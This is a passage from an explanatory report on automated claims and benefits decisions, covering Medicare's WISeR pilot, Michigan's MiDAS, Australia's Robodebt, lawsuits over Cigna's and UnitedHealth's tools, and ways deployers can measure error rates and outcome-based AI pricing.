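As with private insurers, a high denial rate doesn't by itself mean that the denials were wrong, especially since firms can deny a request for technical errors under the guide. One patient's request can also produce several denials. To set the discount, CMS already calculates how often contractors refused the same treatments in 2025, so it could publish that rate beside each firm's new one. The rate would probably rise somewhat even if every decision were right, because contractors used to examine far fewer cases.

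CMS gave Congress a more favourable account of speed. In a reply that the House Democrats quote, it said initial data showed firms taking from less than a day to about three days to decide. If those figures are averages, they could be accurate even if some waits were very long. A firm that answered 98 requests in one day each and two in 83 days each would average 2.6 days.

The Democrats also objected that CMS seemed to measure review time only up to the firm's decision, although a doctor needs a tracking number to submit the bill. A regional contractor generates that number, which can take 24 to 36 hours according to the guide. One medical office reported waiting more than a month and a half. *WISeR in Practice*, Virtix Health's answers to doctors' offices, says CMS advised the firm to share decisions before the number arrived to avoid delaying care. Sharing decisions early helps if the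 office is willing to go ahead without the number.

CMS was also finding problems itself. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six firms between early February and mid-March:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters.
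- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its denials raised questions about whether it was following CMS's guidance.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. These letters show that CMS was supervising the firms and noticed failures within weeks. As Hanson points out, they don't show how many patients went without care they needed.

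### What hospitals reported

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Maria Cantwell's office in April, gives the University of Washington medical system's figures on delays. Responses to approval requests took an average of 15 to 20 days, whereas approval had previously taken one day for urgent cases and three for others. Almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for spinal injections.

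The report also cites a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, which found that waits had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight. The text describes this as the time to get approval, but the table describes it as the time to complete the procedure, so it is unclear what the wait covers. The second reading fits better with the University of Washington's figures.

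These numbers come from organisations that lose income when Medicare denies a treatment, and a senator who opposes the pilot published them. They also cover only one of the six firms. But the hospitals know when they sent each request and when the answer came, and CMS's own letter to Virtix supports some of their complaints. The delays are more credible than the report's suggestion that AI caused them.

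One patient in the report, 78-year-old Michael Edgerly, had such severe back pain that he couldn't leave the house. Virtix denied his injection on 4 March, and it was approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection. If the approval followed a resubmission, as the dates suggest, the safeguard worked as CMS intended and Virtix earned nothing from the denial, but Edgerly still spent the weeks before approval at home in pain.

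### Was it the AI or the launch?

Starting in January 2026, doctors had to ask permission for treatments that had not needed it before, new firms had to connect their systems to Medicare's, and those firms used AI and earned money from denials. Any of these changes could have harmed a patient who waited six weeks.

Haste seems to have caused much of the early trouble. CMS named the firms on 6 November, eight weeks before the pilot began. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS would not postpone the launch, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Some features were still unfinished in April.

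Ohio therefore provides a useful, though unplanned, comparison. In a March feedback survey, medical offices there reported long waits for answers and patients crying in pain. If Innovaccer was still approving everything, those patients were waiting because approvals or tracking numbers didn't reach their doctors, not because AI had judged their treatment unnecessary. Anyone judging the firm by its denial rate would have thought Ohio's patients were doing well.

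This doesn't explain all of Washington's problems. Some were plainly faults in the portal, such as a case list that made patients' names hard to see, which Virtix later corrected. But hospitals also complained about the decisions themselves, reporting denials that didn't match the clinical criteria, and CMS had its own doubts about Virtix's pattern of denials. Poor software could have caused these problems, but so could hurried clinicians, a strict reading of Medicare's rules or the payment formula. EFF had asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, and after the September release it said that important questions about the AI systems remained.

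Faults caused by the rushed launch should fade as the firms repair their systems, but complaints continued after the first quarter. In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous", while officials maintained that prior authorization could reduce fraud and contain costs. If delays shrink over the next year but wrongful denials don't, the launch will no longer be a good explanation for the denials. Checking this requires quarterly figures on response times, denials and reversals, which the House Democrats requested.

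### Why the savings will be hard to measure

A large fall in spending would not prove that WISeR works either, because Medicare cut the price it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day the pilot began. KFF reports that most applications now cost Medicare $127.28 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects the change to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026.

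Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the WISeR treatments in 2024. A 90% fall in spending on them would reduce the total by about 75% (0.83 × 0.90), even if the firms never denied a request. Anyone who credited WISeR with the difference in spending between 2025 and 2026 would be measuring mostly the price cut.

Comparing the six states with others should remove much of this effect, because the new prices apply everywhere, but only if the states were similar to begin with. In 2024, skin substitutes made up $674 of the $748 that Medicare spent per person on WISeR treatments in Oklahoma, and $143 of the $202 in Ohio. The price cut alone would reduce total spending on these treatments by about 81% in Oklahoma and 64% in Ohio. The lower price also makes skin substitutes less profitable to supply, so doctors may use fewer of them even without WISeR.

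The payment formula accounts for this problem. If the benchmark used KFF's average 2024 price of $21,200, a firm would earn $5,300 for each denial before the discount, compared with $530 after a 90% price cut. CMS therefore adjusts old claims to current prices, and after a major policy change it can use only claims from after the change. Any public estimate of WISeR's savings needs the same correction. It should also subtract the firms' share and the cost of replacement care. A full account should include hospitals' spending on extra staff, even though Medicare doesn't pay for it directly.

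KFF expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year, partly because most of the people affected receive pain treatments, not skin substitutes. Some of the denials will have spared patients a useless or risky procedure, a benefit that would not appear in the complaints or the savings figures.

### Congress and the pilot's future

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice creating the WISeR pilot was a rule because it substantially affected the rights of patients and providers. CMS should therefore have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not address whether WISeR's decisions were right.

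Democrats then tried to repeal WISeR. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the attempt failed in July on a party-line vote, which Hanson puts at 46 to 50. Some Republicans had also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on spending federal money on it, but the bill stalled. The government's temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could revive the ban.

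CMS has postponed two of the pilot's planned treatments, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. But it may still expand the pilot. An internal plan from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. According to the plan, some of these would need much faster decisions. Delays of 15 to 20 days left patients in Washington waiting in pain for injections, and a delay that long could do far more harm to someone waiting for cancer treatment.

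## Inquiries and court records on automated claims decisions

WISeR's working records became public within a year because a campaign group sued for them. Official inquiries and courts can often obtain more, including internal emails, test results and sworn testimony. An inquiry can also reopen closed cases that nobody appealed, which routine figures leave out, and in Michigan most of those cases turned out to have been wrongly decided.

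### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The system searched for benefit fraud, and it could find people guilty and penalize them without an employee reviewing the case. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases before the agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015.

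MiDAS generated figures for fraud findings and penalties, and a false accusation raised both as much as a true one. The penalties also overstated the money the agency collected. When the agency later began reversing findings, it owed a refund in only 13% of the cases in one large batch, and in many of the others it had never collected anything.

Claimants saw the harm first. Northern Express describes Theresa Martin, who drew benefits while underemployed in 2013, received a bill for almost $9,000, and was later cleared. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who later ran the agency, with exposing the false findings. But few of the accused appealed. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not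 appeal in time.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, under pressure from a lawsuit and a member of Congress. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
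| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had already gone through appeals. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. If that rate held for all 4,955, the method used earlier for insurance denials would put the share of all findings that would not be affirmed on appeal between 7% and 99%, a range that only the review could narrow.

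An overturn rate by itself is weak evidence of how many decisions were wrong overall. In Michigan, 92% of appealed fraud findings were overturned, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Medicare Advantage insurers also reverse most of the denials that people appeal, but federal auditors who sampled from all denials found a much lower error rate.

News reports often give the error rate of MiDAS as 93%. That figure comes from the first 22,427 cases reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017), and the final figure for fully automated findings was 85%. Both figures include people who owed money. The agency said most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

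Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to one cause, a fault in importing data that meant the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. Another cause was that the agency took the wages employers reported each quarter and spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. An honest claimant who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 every week and hidden eight weeks of work.

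Averaging still caused errors when an investigator looked at the case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had some staff involvement, and averaging was the reason for 72% of them. Staff who follow the same rule as the software will repeat its mistakes. Investigators' findings still held up much better than the computer's, perhaps because investigators caught other errors, but they may also have received a different mix of cases.

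Some of the reversed findings may have been right. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. This was fair to people whom the agency could not prove guilty, but it means the reversal rate includes accusations that were merely unproven as well as those that were false.

Michigan's MiDAS system made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and the review took another two years. The agency then began refunding $20.8 million. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a state lawyer later told a court that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims from the six years before its launch. Jennifer Lord, who had sued on behalf of claimants in 2015, feared that some of those earlier claimants had no remedy left.

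### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made the same mistake by averaging over a whole year. Its Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, so its promised benefit was the amount of money recovered. Debts raised against people who owed nothing added to that total.

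The scheme divided a person's income for the tax year evenly across the year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the debt came from the difference between this average and the income the person reported while receiving payments. In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. The job ends, and from January to June the person receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

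| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | A$200 |

On the averaged figures, the government overpaid by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights:

13 × (600 − 200) = A$5,200

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year are those whose earnings change. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, adds in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

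Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that there was already heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government also had warnings from its own appeals system, where tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could correct one person's debt, but the government kept raising debts against others based on averaging alone until November 2019.

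Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* in Mortgage Business. The government agreed to settle a class action in 2020. SBS News reports that about 45% of those who received compensation got less than A$100.

A royal commission into the robodebt scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began work in August 2022. Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The government gave this one more than 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She also criticised the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies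 that should have protected the public (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard, *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*).

These findings establish that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The inquiry explained the failure but came too late to end it, eight years after the scheme began and more than three and a half years after the scheme stopped relying on averaging alone.

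### What carries over from fixed rules to AI

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules written by people rather than learning from data, so their error rates don't show how often a modern AI system would be wrong. A current system could probably read payslips, detect that a job ended in December and ask the claimant a question before accusing them.

The lessons that do carry over are about how the software was used. Both governments acted on a guess and left people to disprove it, sometimes with records that were years old. Each new accusation took very little work to make, so one bad assumption could affect tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone corrected it. A better model would make fewer bad guesses, but an agency that counted only findings and debts would still record the rest as successes.

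AI could also make errors harder to find. Once Michigan's staff reopened the cases, they could trace most reversals in one large batch to a single practice and look for it in the other cases. A model that has learned from millions of past decisions may make many different mistakes that don't come from any single rule. The organization using it can still measure its error rate by checking a sample of cases, but may struggle to explain the errors or find everyone affected.

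### Cigna and one denial a second

The insurance cases are at a much earlier stage, and most of what people say about them is still allegation. The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check whether a billed test or treatment matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) summarises a lawsuit alleging that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

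Cigna responds that PxDx speeds up payment of routine claims. Both accounts could be true, because a system can pay most claims immediately and leave the mismatches for a doctor to reject in bulk. Cigna's measure of success, the speed of payment, covers only the claims it pays, so it can't show whether the refusals were right.

A doctor can't read a patient's records in a second, but may be able to confirm an obvious billing error, such as a claim for a pregnancy scan with a diagnosis of a broken wrist. If the alleged speed is accurate, it is good evidence that doctors weren't exercising medical judgement, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Measuring that would require a review of the denied claims, like Michigan's.

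The patients' case against Cigna began in 2023. A *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a larger group, and Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request. The court has therefore not yet decided who the case covers or whether Cigna did anything wrong.

### UnitedHealth and the 90% error rate

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, and produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date.

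The plaintiffs are patients and the families of patients who have died. They allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. The figure is based on a single sentence claiming that over 90% of denials are reversed on internal appeal or by administrative judges. The plaintiffs made that claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. So the 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that are overturned, and it doesn't measure how often the tool's predictions are wrong.

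The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but they took this figure from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different market. Even if both figures were right, the error rate could be almost anything, because 99.8% of denials would have gone unchallenged.

The inspector general's figures for nursing admissions suggest that the plaintiffs' alleged appeal rate is far below the actual rate, while their alleged overturn rate is close to it. But those figures leave out cases where coverage ended during a stay, which many of the plaintiffs' complaints are about.

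The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. By their account, independent reviewers repeatedly upheld the decisions to end Frank Perry's care, and Perry fell several times after going home. Glennette Kell, who could not walk after emergency leg surgery, won an appeal on 27 September 2023. UnitedHealthcare had sent a second denial the day before, and Kell lost the appeals that followed. Official figures would count Kell's first appeal as a success, although it extended coverage only briefly. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare how often patients who win such appeals then receive another notice ending their coverage.

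#### A target that makes predictions come true

The measure of success in this case was allegedly how closely patients' stays matched the software's predictions. The plaintiffs say staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, or about four hours for a 17-day stay, and could lose their jobs if they didn't. Potter attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

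If the target existed, meeting it would not show that the predictions were good. Many patients can't afford to stay once their insurer stops paying. If the software predicts 17 days and coverage ends on day 17, the patient probably leaves around then, and the prediction looks accurate whether or not the patient was ready to leave. If the shortened stay entered the database, it could make later predictions shorter. A better check would compare the rates of falls, returns to hospital and deaths after discharge with those of similar patients whose doctors chose the date.

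#### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Democratic majority staff wrote it, though a Republican also signed the July 2026 follow-up letter. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare denied.

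| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All prior authorization requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Insurers had to publish only their overall denial rate, which rose 0.3 percentage points while the rate for care after a hospital stay rose 14 points, more than doubling. If the denial rate for everything else stayed the same, care after a hospital stay made up only about 2% of requests (0.3 ÷ 14), too few to shift the average much.

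According to the documents, a UnitedHealthcare committee learned in early 2021 that one tool for assisting reviewers saved six to ten minutes per request, and that tests of another model had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be right, since software can catch details that people overlook. To check it, independent doctors would have had to judge those cases without knowing which decisions involved the model, and the published minutes mention no such check.

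CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it used the label "Mistake" for approvals it would rather have denied. In 2022 it put aside a plan to require fewer authorisations because the plan would have reduced the savings too much.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials before they harmed anyone. It could also approve requests only when the patient would probably appeal a denial, and deny equally strong requests from patients unlikely to appeal. This second use would make the insurer's appeals record look better without making its decisions fairer.

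The investigation didn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase in denials. UnitedHealthcare told the court that it began using the tool in July 2019, but denials of nursing care rose most sharply after naviHealth took over managing this care in 2021. naviHealth's staff, contracts and policies could all have contributed. The report calls the data troubling regardless of whether software or people made the decisions.

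Some of UnitedHealthcare's highest denial rates are unrelated to the nH Predict algorithm, as far as the court record shows. In June 2024 the company denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) accepts evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, so these denials are probably not evidence of the algorithm's effects.

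#### The company's denial and the state of the case

UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) called it a guide to the help a patient may need, and said decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The Senate investigators found a 2022 naviHealth presentation in which a coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it implied the tool decided admissions.

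The court has dismissed most of the plaintiffs' original claims because federal law overrides them. The rest of the case is mainly a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. Either side could therefore win regardless of how many denials were medically wrong.

In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's design goals, the savings expected from buying naviHealth, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The court did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not approved the case as a class action.

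*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for that approval, and the case should be ready for trial about a year later. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court told the parties to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. Patients and their families, and then reporters at the health news site STAT, had warned about the tool by 2023. A trial in December 2027 would come more than four years after the first complaint, and any correction will come too late to change the care of most of the patients involved.

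### Why inquiries can't show how common these failures are

Governments rarely spend millions investigating a system that seems to work. Australia budgeted about A$30 million for the Robodebt commission only after years of protest and a class action. Michigan reopened its cases after lawyers, journalists and a member of Congress took up the claimants' cause. The systems that reach an inquiry are therefore among the worst, and their error rates can't be applied to other systems.

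Inquiries and court cases also miss some bad systems. Robodebt sent letters demanding money, which gave people a reason to complain and something to show a lawyer. A system that quietly approves too little, or discourages people from applying, leaves less evidence and may never face an inquiry.

Another weakness of lawsuits is that the parties can settle before anyone establishes the facts. A settlement would compensate some of UnitedHealth's patients sooner than a trial would, but it could leave the public without a reliable error rate for nH Predict. In that case, people would probably keep quoting the unproven figure of 90%.

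## What deployers can measure instead

A deployer can learn its own error rate without a court or an inquiry, because it already holds the case files. Michigan learned its rate by reopening closed cases years after the damage. A company can reopen a random sample of closed cases every month, starting before software makes its first decision.

### Five measures for any service

These measures suit a help desk, a platform or an insurer.

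| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | People who return about the same problem within seven days, by any channel ÷ people whose case closed | Phone, chat, email and complaint records, linked by customer | Linking the records | Hide the phone number, or label the second contact as a new problem |
| Expert review | Wrong outcomes ÷ closed cases reviewed | A random sample of closed cases, contested or not, with full files | Reviewers' time | Choose lenient reviewers, or drop awkward cases as ineligible |
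| Holdout comparison | Result in the automated group − result in the holdout group | Random assignment and the same outcome measure for both groups | Keeping staff and the old process | Understaff the holdout group |
| Results by subgroup and severity | Errors in a group ÷ cases in that group, with severe errors counted separately | Language, region, type of case and harm done | Larger samples | Merge small groups, or call severe errors minor |
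| Full cost per correct outcome | (Deployer's costs + value of the time people spend) ÷ correct outcomes | Staff and software bills, and the time customers, users or doctors' offices spend | Surveys or time logs | Leave out waiting, forms and appeals |

Repeat contact is easy to measure once the records are linked, and it covers every customer. Expert review can also find people who gave up, but only in the sample reviewed. Neither method can distinguish a change caused by the AI from one caused by a sales promotion, but comparison with a holdout group can. In that comparison, each case should count towards the group it started in. Otherwise, passing hard cases from a chatbot to staff improves the chatbot's figures and worsens the staff's.

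Severe errors need their own count because they can rise while total errors fall. Suppose staff make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, two of them severe, and software makes 40 in the same number of decisions, six of them severe. Total errors have fallen by a fifth, but severe errors have tripled. A deployer could combine the two counts in one weighted score, but the weights are a matter of judgement, so publishing both counts is safer.

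Full cost per correct outcome also needs care. In the invented shop with 1,000 contacts, the bot cut the true cost from $8,000 to $5,160 and the number of solved problems from 900 to 798. Suppose a staff contact takes 12 minutes of the customer's time, a bot conversation takes five, and an hour is worth $15 to the customer. Adding that time brings the totals to $11,000 and $7,970:

Staff only: 11,000 ÷ 900 = $12.22 per solved problem

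With the bot: 7,970 ÷ 798 = $9.99 per solved problem

The bot still has the better ratio, so the deployer should also divide the saving by the number of solutions lost. The shop and its customers together save $3,030 and lose 102 solutions, or about $30 saved per solution lost. If an unsolved problem costs the shop and the customer more than that in total, the change does net harm.

### Adapting the measures to each service

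In customer service, the best evidence that a problem was solved is often in the company's own systems. A shop can check whether the refund left its account. Where no such record exists, it can ask the customer. Suppose that of 1,000 chatbot conversations, 300 customers confirm that the answer helped, 400 go silent and 300 ask for a person. Counting silence as success gives a resolution rate of 70%, and counting only the confirmed successes gives 30%. If the shop asks a random 200 of the silent customers a few days later and 120 say the problem is solved, the estimate is 54% (300 + 0.6 × 400 = 540). Some people won't reply, and a shop could inflate the estimate by asking before the refund was due.

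Abandonment is the share of people who leave before getting either a relevant answer or a person. A reviewer has to read a sample to measure it, since software can't easily tell whether someone who stopped responding was satisfied or disgusted. Average time to reach a person is a poor measure because it leaves out people who hang up. A better measure is, of the people who ask for a person, the share who reach one within, say, three minutes, counting the full wait for any callback. A company could still cheat by having someone say hello and then put the caller on hold.

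A platform needs two random samples for each language. A sample of removed posts shows the share of removals that were wrongful, and a sample of views of posts that stayed up shows the share of views that went to missed violations. The platform should publish both rates, and people should label at least part of each sample without seeing the software's answer. Time to restore should be measured from the removal, not the appeal, because a protest group that gets its account back the day after the protest has lost most of the account's value. A platform could shorten the average by restoring easy cases quickly and leaving hard ones undecided, so the figure should include posts that are still down.

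For insurers, the central measure is the share of first decisions in a random sample that were correct. The sample has to include approvals, which nobody appeals. For each wrong decision, reviewers should note whether it was wrong on the evidence the insurer had at the time or only on evidence that arrived later.

Deployers can measure delay to care from the first request to the treatment, including time spent on resubmissions and appeals. They should count patients who never get the treatment separately, since those patients have no end date. The reversal rate should be the share of all refusals that are later reversed, not just of those appealed, and an insurer that reverses a refusal and then refuses again shouldn't get credit for the reversal.

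### How many cases it takes

The sample for an audit depends on the error rate p and the margin of error d that the deployer will accept:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The required sample size depends on the error rate and the margin of error, but hardly at all on the number of decisions, so an insurer with four million denials needs about the same sample size as one with 100,000. At a 13% error rate, the federal auditors' estimate for Medicare Advantage denials, a margin of one percentage point takes about 4,350 cases. At a 5% error rate, a margin of two points takes about 460. A platform that needs separate results for ten languages may find the wider margin a sensible compromise, since it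 must draw a sample for each language.

Measuring rare events takes much larger samples. If one view in 1,000 shows a violation, a sample of 1,825 views would contain about two. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes roughly 96,000 views. A platform can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from posts its software flags as suspicious and giving each of those posts less weight in the estimate.

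Comparing two groups also takes large numbers. Suppose repeat contact is 43%, as at Alibaba, and the deployer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,700 contacts in each group

The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the rise, so even this test would miss one such rise in five. The groups don't have to be equal in size. A deployer that automates nine contacts in ten needs about 5,350 contacts in the holdout group and 48,150 in the automated group, which a large company might collect in weeks.

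Both calculations assume that contacts are independent, but contacts with the same worker resemble each other. If the deployer assigns workers rather than customers to each group, the sample must therefore grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of contacts per worker and ρ measures the resemblance. With 50 contacts per worker and a ρ of only 0.02, the test needs almost twice as many contacts. Assigning customers at random avoids most of this increase.

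### Paying by the resolution

Several vendors now charge for results instead of software licences. This should give them a reason to solve problems, but whether it does depends on what they count as a result.

- Fin charges $0.99 and counts 24 hours of silence after an answer. Silence after a question from the software is free. A planned transfer to a person can also cost $0.99, because Fin bills for completing the procedure that led to it.
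- Salesforce charges $2. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, gives its rule, under which a conversation needs at least two turns and no explicitly negative final feedback. Silence counts after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call.
- HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the software must have shared a source or performed an action, and the customer must not have asked for a person within 72 hours. Negative feedback after that doesn't change the result.
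- Zendesk has used three tiers since May 2026. After 72 hours of silence, a language model reads the conversation. If it judges the request satisfied, Zendesk counts a "verified" resolution against the customer's paid allowance. If not, the conversation is merely "contained" and free.
- Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* also leaves the verdict to a language model, and requires a complete answer with no transfer to staff.
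- Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that the company agrees the criteria with each client and in most cases doesn't charge for an unresolved or escalated conversation.

Fin, Salesforce and HubSpot therefore count a conversation as a success when the customer goes silent, and Zendesk does so if a model also classifies it as one. Salesforce promised in its July 2026 launch announcement that there would be no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rule its product executive gave Martin, the charge is waived only if the customer says they are unhappy before leaving. Asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce can't see why people leave.

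A worker who spots a bad answer and steps in unasked can also raise the software's resolution rate. HubSpot can still count a conversation as resolved after a manual transfer to a worker. Fin likewise charges if a worker joins after the software has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

Many satisfied people never say thank you, so silence isn't always a sign of failure. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a user who called "assumed resolution" a misnomer reported in January 2025 that customers had confirmed a resolution in close to 30% of conversations. By the user's account, the company had already filtered out its most important clients and those with requests Fin couldn't handle. That is one company's experience with an old version of Fin. If another 30% of its conversations had ended in silence after an answer, counting them as resolved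 would have roughly doubled the bill.

In the invented shop, 600 conversations ended with the bot, and 330 of them solved the customer's problem. If nobody in the other 270 asked for a person, and those who came back did so by phone, a vendor that counts silence as a resolution would bill for all 600. At $0.99 per conversation, the shop would pay $594, or $1.80 per solved problem. At $2, it would pay $1,200, or $3.64 per solved problem.

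The charge gives the shop a reason to audit its resolutions, which a free containment figure doesn't, but the reason is weak when a staff contact costs $8. If a customer gives up instead of contacting staff, the shop still saves $6 after paying the vendor $2.

A language-model check is an improvement, and with its free tier Zendesk gives up revenue that it would collect under Fin's rule. Still, the vendor uses its own model to determine what it can bill. A deployer could ask for a contract under which it pays only if the customer doesn't return by any channel within seven days, and the bill is reduced by the share of false resolutions in an independent sample. For the shop, that share would be 45%. The vendor would probably want a higher price, and might pass difficult customers to staff sooner, which could be better for those customers.

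### What the rules make companies publish

American insurers must now publish approval, denial and overturn rates, but not the counts behind them. Select Health published its counts anyway, and the figures for two of its plans show how much information the counts add.

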